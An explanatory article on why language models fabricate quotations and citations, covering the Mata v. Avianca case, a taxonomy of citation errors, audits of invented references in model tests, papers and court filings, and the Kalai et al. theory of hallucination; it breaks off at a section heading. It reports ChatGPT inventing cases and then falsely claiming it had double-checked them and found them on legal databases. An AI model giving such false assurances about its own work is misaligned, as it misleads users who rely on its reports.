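# Why Language Models Fabricate Quotations and Citations

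## What counts as a fabricated quotation or citation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its output sometimes includes references to papers, books or court cases that do not exist, or quotations that nobody wrote or said. Researchers, journalists and judges usually call these errors "hallucinations", a loose term for any false output presented as fact. Invented references and quotations are one kind of hallucination, and the court case that made them famous contains nearly every variety of them.

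### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to answer that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

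In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed Schwartz's exchange with ChatGPT from his chat history. Schwartz first asked for an argument, and ChatGPT returned a general discussion without case law. He then asked it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up", and six invented cases went into the brief.

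Of the invented cases, the brief relied most on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which it quoted at length. The citation refers to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, printed in volume 925 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, starting at page 1339. The software developer Simon Willison collected the filings in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023). The invented passages sound like a real judicial opinion. In one, the judges supposedly wrote, "We see no reason why the same rule should not apply". Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find the case, the quotation, or anything resembling either.

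Castel ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce the opinions, and they filed excerpts that also came from ChatGPT. The *Varghese* excerpt lists a panel of three real federal judges, but one of them sits on a different appeals court. Its docket number belongs to another case. The excerpt begins with a claim for the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight in Bangkok. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

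At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, what its source was, and whether the other cases were fake. Mind Matters (2023), a technology news site, printed the replies. ChatGPT first replied that *Varghese* was a real case. The second reply contained an apology for earlier confusion, then the words "Upon double-checking, I found that the case", followed by the full citation and an assurance that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases. The third reply was that the other cases were real too. Schwartz gave the court conflicting accounts of when he had asked, and Castel counted this against him.

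Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca, and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. LoDuca had signed the brief without reading any of the cases in it. Castel sanctioned the lawyers for bad faith, mainly because they stood by the cases after Avianca had reported that it could not find them. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool.

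Many courts have since dealt with the same problem. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, listed 1,455 decisions by May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, put the database's total at 2,184 in October. These totals count decisions in which a judge addressed the problem, and they can't be used to calculate how often filings contain invented material because nobody knows how much went unnoticed.

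### How a language model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks: a common word, part of a rarer word, a few digits, a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

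P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". After "*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d", nearly all the probability goes to numbers, because a page number always comes next in that format. The model has to put some number there. No step in this loop consults a list of real cases.

Because of the randomness, ChatGPT gave different responses to the same prompt when Willison asked it in May 2023 for a complete summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it produced a realistic fake, and sometimes it apologized that it could find no information about the case.

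The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it reliably responds to questions with useful-looking replies, such as a list of cases when a user writes "show me more cases".

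A model can draw facts from its parametric memory, meaning whatever it can recall from its trained weights alone, or from its context, which includes the prompt, any supplied documents, and its own output so far. Many current assistants also use retrieval, in which software searches for documents and places them in the context before the model answers. As Willison pointed out, ChatGPT had no means of double-checking anything for Schwartz. The *Varghese* decision did not exist, so the model's weights could not have held it, but by then the context contained a confident citation of it. Willison suspected that people in the training data commonly answer "are you sure?" with "yes, I double-checked", so a system that continues dialogue plausibly will produce the same reassurance. This explanation fits how the models work.

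A language model processes each token in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A feature is a direction in the hidden state, roughly a recurring pattern in those numbers, that represents something a person would recognise, such as a familiar name. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the hidden states, such as whether the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent are right.

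### Five kinds of error

The fake *Varghese* opinion cites other cases, and Castel checked them. His findings include an example of every kind of error below except misattribution, so the example for that one is made up.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The cited work does not exist | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153. There is no such case; *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* begins on that page |
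| Corrupted reference | The work is real, but one or more details are wrong | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision of 1996, at 516 U.S. 217. ChatGPT's version has the Eleventh Circuit, 2008, at 516 F.3d 1237 |
| Fabricated quotation | The named source does not contain the words | *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real case with a correct citation, plus a passage about the Montreal Convention that is not in it |
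| Misattribution | A real quotation or finding carries the wrong source's name | A genuine sentence from *Tseng*, credited to *Zicherman* |
| Unsupported citation | The source is real and the details are right, but it does not say what the writer cites it for | *In re Rimstat*, cited on bankruptcy; the decision concerns sanctions for lawyers' misconduct |

Misattribution also happens in practice. The OECD incident record *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) lists both fabricated and misattributed quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* and gives ChatGPT and Claude as their origin.

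Lawyers use similar but coarser categories. In a suit against the retailer Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas listed the errors in an AI-assisted brief as nonexistent quotations, "nonexistent and incorrect citations", and misrepresentations of what the cited authorities held. The second category combines fabricated and corrupted references. Charlotin's database also has three headings, and lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for *Mata*. Those totals match Castel's findings if *Zicherman* and another corrupted reference are counted as "misrepresented". Because different counters can classify the same error as fabricated or misrepresented, published figures on "fabricated citations" are hard to compare.

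A fabricated quotation can also become an unsupported citation if someone removes only the quotation marks. In January 2026 the defendants in a Delaware dispute over legal fees told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool and filed a corrected version the next day. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the correction had "merely deleted quotation marks" and kept the false account of the law. The corrected brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve, but *Perconti* is about spending corporate funds on oneself. Unsupported citations like this are harder to spot than invented quotations, which a text search exposes, because somebody has to read the case to find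 out that it does not support the point. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee according to Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), paid $2,500.

### How these errors differ from ordinary mistakes

ChatGPT's first answer to Schwartz, which cited no cases, contained an ordinary mistake. It said that the time limit depends on the law of the country where the passenger sues. Castel noted that courts have generally held instead that the Convention aims at a uniform limit across countries. A lawyer could word that mistake in many ways, argue about how wrong it is, and perhaps find a court that leaned toward it.

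None of this applies to the case citation 925 F.3d 1339, because one exact string is correct for a given case and a publisher or court has it on record. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, similarly observe that each field of a scientific reference, such as the author list, the year or the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), has a definite value in publishers' databases, whereas the truth of free text is often ambiguous. These definite values make references easier to check by machine.

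It also means that a nearly correct quotation or citation is still wrong. A DOI with one wrong character leads to a different paper or to nothing, whereas a population estimate that is off by one per cent still informs the reader. A quotation with one word changed may still give the reader the right idea, but it is wrong because quotation marks indicate the source's exact words.

Every detail in a reference also has to be correct. If a model got each of six fields right nine times in ten, independently, only 53 per cent of its references would be fully correct (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Real errors tend to occur together. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with web search switched on and found that 83.6 per cent of fields were correct, but only 50.9 per cent of entries were fully correct. They scored about eight fields per entry, so independent errors at that rate would have left under a quarter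 of the entries fully correct. They describe some entries with a single wrong field and others where the author, title and venue are all wrong because the model has in effect supplied a different work.

Another difference lies in the mix of regular form and arbitrary content, which Castel's findings illustrate. For eight of the false citations, he named the real decision at that volume and page and gave its year. In all eight, the year in ChatGPT's citation fits the volume. Volume 925 of F.3d contains decisions from 2019, for example, and volume 738 of F.2d contains decisions from 1984. The court is right in four of the eight, but none of the named cases is on the cited page. Eight citations from one lawyer's conversations are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. Volumes appear in order, so many real citations pair a given volume with the same year or two, and a model can learn the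 pairing. Nothing about the name Varghese points to page 1339, so a model would have to know the page already. In two of the eight (*Holliday* and another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*), ChatGPT's citation gives the exact first page of a real decision from the right court and year, so it may have reproduced a genuine citation and attached a made-up name to it.

Perhaps the most damaging difference from an ordinary mistake is that an invented reference looks like evidence, so it gives readers a reason to believe the false claim. People cite so that others can check, and readers take a precise citation as a sign that someone already has. Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and cited it anyway. He told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get: "I just never thought it could be made up." Elsewhere he mentioned the case captions, the judges'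 names and the detailed facts as signs of reliability. Castel did not believe all of his account, but those details are part of a standard form that a language model produces whether or not the case exists.

### Where the line blurs

A scientific paper may have more than one correct citation because it can exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, each with its own year and venue. Rao and Callison-Burch found more than one citable version for 13 per cent of the 997 papers they first sampled, and for 45 per cent of those in quantum computing. A model that gives the preprint's year for a journal article has made no error if the rest of the entry also describes the preprint. If the entry mixes details from the two versions, the reference is corrupted, even though the model evidently had information about the paper.

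The boundary between corrupted and fabricated references is not sharp either. ChatGPT's version of the real *Zicherman* citation kept the parties' names and the volume number, 516, but got the reporter, page, court and year wrong. It counts as corrupted because a reader can still identify the real case, which would have been impossible if the names had been wrong too.

The line between fabricated citations and errors about ordinary facts is not sharp. A wrong birthday, for example, is more like a wrong page number than a muddled account of treaty law. A birthday has one correct value, and the day, month and year must all be right. Its format is regular, but the date can't be worked out from the person's name. Unlike a citation or quotation, however, a birthday isn't offered as evidence for another statement or as someone's exact words. It is also much shorter than a quotation, which may have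 to match its source over dozens of tokens in a row. Experiments on birthdays and similar facts are therefore a reasonable guide to why a model gets a year or a page number wrong, but a weaker guide to why it invents a whole judicial opinion or attributes an invented sentence to a judge.

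## How often models fabricate references, and in what settings

When researchers ask language models for academic references and look up every one, between about 10 and 95 per cent are wrong or invented, depending on the model, the subject and the method of counting. In published papers the share is much lower, usually below half a per cent, but it has grown quickly since 2024. The large audits cover only references, so how often models invent quotations is still unknown.

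### Tests of models

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science. Each prompt named an area and asked for 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, with authors, title, venue and year. Software searched for each title in a computer science bibliography, in Google Scholar and on the web. A reference passed if its title was at least 90 per cent similar to a real one, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title.

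The software rejected 50.3 per cent of the 331,809 references that Xu and colleagues could extract. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest failure rate, at 14.2 per cent, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, at 94.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 21.8 per cent, GPT-5 on 50.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 59.5 per cent. The software made few mistakes on this material. When the team checked 400 rejected references by hand, 392 had been correctly rejected, and all 400 of the accepted references they checked were real. Some of the prompts had web search switched on through a third-party service, so the models did not always have to rely only on what they remembered from training. The setting made no consistent difference, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may not have activated the vendors' own search tools.

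*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten commercial models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser looked up 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and scored each from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. References scoring 80 or more counted as real and the rest as hallucinated. By that standard, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

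Those headline rates include many references to real papers. More than half of the failures (58.3 per cent) scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another language model search the web for 75 references in that range, and it judged 71 of them to be real. If all the references in that range are counted as real, the overall failure rate drops from 41.7 to 17.4 per cent, and the rates for the ten models range from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the failures, or about 2.5 per cent of all the references, did not detectably resemble any indexed work. The scoring also treats similar errors differently. A reference with the correct title but the wrong authors and year gets 60 points and fails, but one with the correct title and year gets 80 and passes even if every author is wrong.

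The headline rates probably also understate how often references fail when a model relies on memory. When Naser asked for recent papers, 74.1 per cent of the references failed, and when he asked for the most influential papers, 55.0 per cent did, compared with 41.7 per cent overall. The overall rate is likely lower because it includes prompts that supplied a list of real papers and told the model to pick five, which is a much easier task.

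Naser also ran 3,030 prompts that requested no references. The models produced none, and Naser concluded that fabrication is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". But the instructions for those prompts included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." The experiment therefore shows that models can obey an instruction not to cite. It doesn't test what they do when the prompt doesn't mention references, such as when a user asks for an essay or a legal brief, which readers expect to include them.

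### Why the rates differ so much

Two models appear in both audits, and the results disagree for both.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, pass mark 80 | Naser, pass mark 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each audit counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they passed real titles with invented authors and failed real papers whose titles were badly altered. Their "invalid" group therefore includes some corrupted references along with the fabricated ones, and misses other corrupted references. But the definition can't fully explain the disagreement. At Naser's stricter pass mark, DeepSeek did worse than in *GhostCite* and Llama did better, so no single correction would reconcile the two audits.

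Failure rates vary widely by subject. In *GhostCite* they averaged 28.8 per cent for language processing and 80.2 per cent for digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models overall, failed on 97.2 per cent of its references about digital libraries. The models Naser tested failed least often on AI (26.6 per cent) and most often on structural engineering (50.1 per cent), which Naser attributes to how much of each literature is in the training data. Some extreme results have a simpler cause. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, failed on every reference about artificial intelligence, and Xu and colleagues found that it had mostly made these by combining parts of the example papers in their prompt.

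Models make more errors when citing recent papers than when citing older ones. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6 per cent of the references dated 2000 were invalid, rising to 98.8 per cent of those dated 2025. The 2025 figure is close to inevitable for a model working from memory, because models released that year finished training before most of the year's papers appeared. All ten models that Naser tested also failed more often when the prompt asked for recent work.

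The wording of a request can push a model towards guessing. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that could recall only five had to break one of those rules. GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano gave roughly half as many references as the other models and had the two lowest failure rates at the stricter pass mark. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained them to cite only when confident, which is plausible but untested. *GhostCite* found no consistent effect from changing the number requested from 10 to 20 or 30, although all of its prompts required a fixed number.

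Newer models do not consistently fabricate fewer references. Naser found that the rate fell from 45.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 per cent for Haiku 4.5. Naser also cites a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Neither 2026 audit gives a rate for the strongest models available at the end of that year. The models tested in *GhostCite* came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and Naser left out the largest models and those specialised for reasoning.

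Results for GPT-5 vary greatly with the setting and the definition of fabrication. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) report that they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a fully fabricated reference, although its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues put GPT-5's failure rate at 51 per cent. The first result comes from an informal trial of ChatGPT, which can search the web, and the second from a large test through a programming interface. A few extra words in a title would also be enough to fail the *GhostCite* test, even if the paper exists.

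In both audits, real references were more likely than invented ones to recur when a researcher repeated the request. In Naser's data, 88.9 per cent of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real, compared with 28.6 per cent of those it gave once. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a reference was real. Of the titles that three or more models gave, 95.6 per cent were real, compared with 16.5 per cent of those that only one gave. Some prompts included lists of real papers, which may have inflated these figures, since models choosing from the same list will often agree. But Xu and colleagues used no such lists, and valid references also recurred more often in their test.

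Asking a model whether a reference is real works much less well, as Schwartz discovered with *Varghese*. Xu and colleagues had their 13 models judge 100 references, half of them valid, with search switched on. The models were right 38 per cent of the time on average, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They rejected most of the valid references and accepted more than half of the invalid ones.

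### Invented references in published papers

A reference in published work that matches nothing in a database may be invented, but it may also contain a typing error or point to a web page or obscure paper that the database lacks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, worked around this problem and examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed journal articles.

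The team first searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and found matches for 95.1 per cent. A language model then identified the items that were not academic references, and a second attempt at extracting the titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54 per cent. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some of what was still unmatched after that had to be ordinary error, so they did not try to judge individual references. The unmatched share had stayed fairly level until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They treated that level as the normal rate of typing errors and database gaps, and attributed only the excess to language models. Put simply:

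estimated share invented = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suspect the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants that generate citations automatically.

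Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for the whole of 2025, but this figure is uncertain. Their data stop in August, and they assumed that the trend continued to December. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total, and they had examined only a tenth of its recent papers. The method also assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. They still regard the estimate as a lower bound, with good reason, because the method misses some invented references. It counts a real title with the wrong authors as a match, as well as an invented title that several papers have already cited, because Google Scholar by then has a record of it.

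The evidence that language models caused the rise is circumstantial but fairly strong. Papers whose wording suggests heavier AI use contain more unmatched references, as do arXiv subfields where such wording is more common (a correlation of 0.44). The increase is also spread over many papers, each with a few unmatched references among many real ones. One would expect this if authors take a list of real and fabricated references from a chatbot and don't check all of it.

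Other teams have looked at particular conferences and confirmed individual errors by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025, more than half of them from EMNLP, the last conference that year. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences, and Bienz and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four others.

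| Audit | Conferences | Papers affected earlier | Papers affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight in AI and computer security | 0.89% (average, 2020–2024) | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four in high-performance computing | None (2021) | 3.7% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Sakai and colleagues looked only at references that appeared to cite language-processing conferences or arXiv, and counted a reference as invented if a similar paper existed but at least two important details were wrong. Bienz and colleagues included rephrased titles. All three audits still show an increase.

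The best-known count comes from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a Canadian AI-detection company, scanned 4,841 accepted papers, and Shmatko, Adam and colleagues published the results in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the scan found 100 invented references in 53 papers, or 1.1 per cent of those scanned, and each paper had gone through three to five reviewers. Fortune (2026) reported "hundreds" of such citations.

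GPTZero had earlier found 50 invented references in submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026. Bienz and colleagues cite an investigation in which 60 of 300 sampled ICLR submissions (20 per cent) contained at least one AI hallucination. These were submissions, not accepted papers, and the 20 per cent figure applies to all 20,000 submissions only if the 300 were a random sample.

Counts of invalid references would have been far higher if people had not checked the automatic detectors' results. The software in *GhostCite* flagged 2,530 references in published papers. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them and found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, which left 739 invalid references. The software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the 2.2 million references it processed, but invalid references were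 even rarer, so false alarms outnumbered correct flags by more than two to one. In a smaller audit of computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), manual checks reduced 464 candidates to 30.

Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in only 5 per cent of papers with one flagged reference, but in about three-quarters of papers with four or more.

Even a confirmed error may have nothing to do with AI. In the *GhostCite* audit, the share of affected papers was between 0.76 and 0.98 per cent in every year from 2020 to 2024, though ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022. One security paper from 2022 cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", which does not appear in the conference proceedings given in the citation. Sixteen papers cite a real paper called *AugMix* under the same wrong title, and the team traced the mistake to the citation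 button on OpenReview, a website for peer review. The jump in 2025 is therefore better evidence about language models than the total number of errors.

Bienz and colleagues also say they cannot prove that AI produced any of the 38 nonexistent references they found. None of the papers acknowledged using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use. One paper that acknowledged AI help only with grammar contained a link ending in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", but the link was in a genuine reference. Another paper cited an article that existed only as an unfinished draft on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. Somebody had uploaded the draft on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

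Every invented reference in these audits also got past at least one author, and usually past reviewers. Published counts therefore measure how many invented references people fail to catch, and are weak evidence of how often models invent them. The counts can rise because more people use AI, even if the models stay the same, or fall because journals start checking. Checking is limited at present. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 researchers admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their journal versions and estimated that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained.

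### Court filings

Court filings have an extra safeguard because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cited cases. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put Charlotin's database at 2,334 cases on 23 November. Quarterly numbers fell in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. He started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts, and he now thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

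The decline may be real, but the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow. The database gained 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, the quarterly counts imply that only about 700 decisions date from that period, so the rest were presumably older decisions that Charlotin found later. A decision also comes some time after the filing it concerns, so a fall in decisions reflects what lawyers and litigants were doing months earlier. Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so a comparison between countries would partly measure access to records.

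Some of the cases may not involve AI. Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material and, at his discretion, a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal from May 2023, a man without a lawyer cited authorities that did not exist. The judges wrote only that he might have had help with his later submissions, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT, and the database lists the AI tool as "Implied". The British tracker *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) also combines suspected and confirmed cases, which is how it reached 100 in October.

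## Why training on text leads a model to guess rare specifics

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). None of the chatbots searched the web. GPT-4o answered *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek answered *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning* (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama answered *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games* (MIT, 2007).

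Each answer reads like a real dissertation title, roughly fits Kalai's field, and comes with a plausible university and year. The models had learned what such an answer looks like, but none gave the correct title. Kalai and colleagues trace errors like these to pretraining and prove that some would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes.

### Prediction and generation

Pretraining reduces the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of the penalties at each position in the text. Each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

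Suppose a text gives the birthday of an obscure botanist, and the model has no way to work out the date. Spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives a penalty of ln 365, or about 5.9, and no other strategy does better on average. The penalty is infinite if the model puts all its probability on one date and that date is wrong. Predicting "I don't know" doesn't help, because the text goes on to give a date.

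The even spread across dates is a good prediction, but when the model writes text, the software picks one date from it, and that date is wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this conflict with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often write sentences like that, so a good predictor should treat them as likely, but nearly all such sentences would be false if a model made them up.

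### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues turn this conflict into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels each statement as valid or an error. Half the statements are true ones from the training distribution, and the other half are picked at random from all plausible errors.

Any language model can serve as this classifier. One looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement and labels the statement valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. (Each error would get exactly this probability if the model put everything on errors and shared it out evenly.) The theorem then links the two tasks:

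error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, which the proof handles separately. The first is accepting a false statement above the cut-off. Each such statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test. The second is rejecting a true statement below the cut-off. A calibrated model generates statements below the cut-off, as a group, as often as they occur in real text. Few of the possible statements below the cut-off are true, and the model gives each a probability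 of at most 1/|E|, so true ones make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, and the rest of what it generates from below the cut-off is false.

The botanist's birthday shows how close the theorem's lower bound can be to the actual error rate. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. Only the true date is mislabelled, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

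Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors from poor models, which are badly suited to a task even when a pattern exists. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. A model receives that word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

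### Facts that occur once

Kalai and colleagues define birthdays and similar details as arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the answers to all other questions. If the training data don't contain an answer, nothing else in the data reveals it. A trained model can't depend on answers it never saw, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training.

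The error rate therefore depends on how much the training data leave out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of a sample made up of singletons, items that occur exactly once, is a good estimate of the probability that the next draw will be something new. This works because an item removed at random would be new to the rest of the sample only if it was a singleton.

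Suppose a tiny training set contains ten mentions of birthdays. Six are of Einstein's, two are of Marie Curie's, and two are of the birthdays of people who each appear once. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 per cent, so roughly one in five further mentions should concern somebody new. The rate is a share of mentions, which is why it is below half even though two of the four people appear only once.

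Theorem 2 puts these pieces together. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates per question, 100 million examples and perfect calibration:

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000)/10,000 − 0 ≈ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

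At least 18 per cent of the model's responses are then false, provided that questions come up as often as they did in training. The 20 per cent is an illustrative assumption, and the 18 per cent minimum depends on having a lot of training data. With a million examples the minimum falls to about 8 per cent, and with 10,000 it falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees any false responses.

A calibrated model can get every singleton right and still have an error rate this high. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, including the singletons, and guesses evenly on the rest. With the numbers above, its error rate is at most 20.1 per cent, so the best possible calibrated model has an error rate between 18 and 20.1 per cent. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data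 altogether. A real model that also fails to recall some of what it saw will make more errors than this.

### Why training favours calibration

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes it small. Suppose that 70 per cent of real text lies above the cut-off, but only 60 per cent of the model's output does. Raising the probability of everything above the cut-off by a small factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. They show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment is exactly δ. As long as δ is not zero, training can still reduce the loss this way, so any model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with a δ close to zero.

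OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model writes, which is much harder to measure.

The theorem therefore applies only to base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, that are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Post-training can make a chatbot more like this program, although most tests of language models reward guessing because they give no credit for admitting ignorance.

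### Testing the theory

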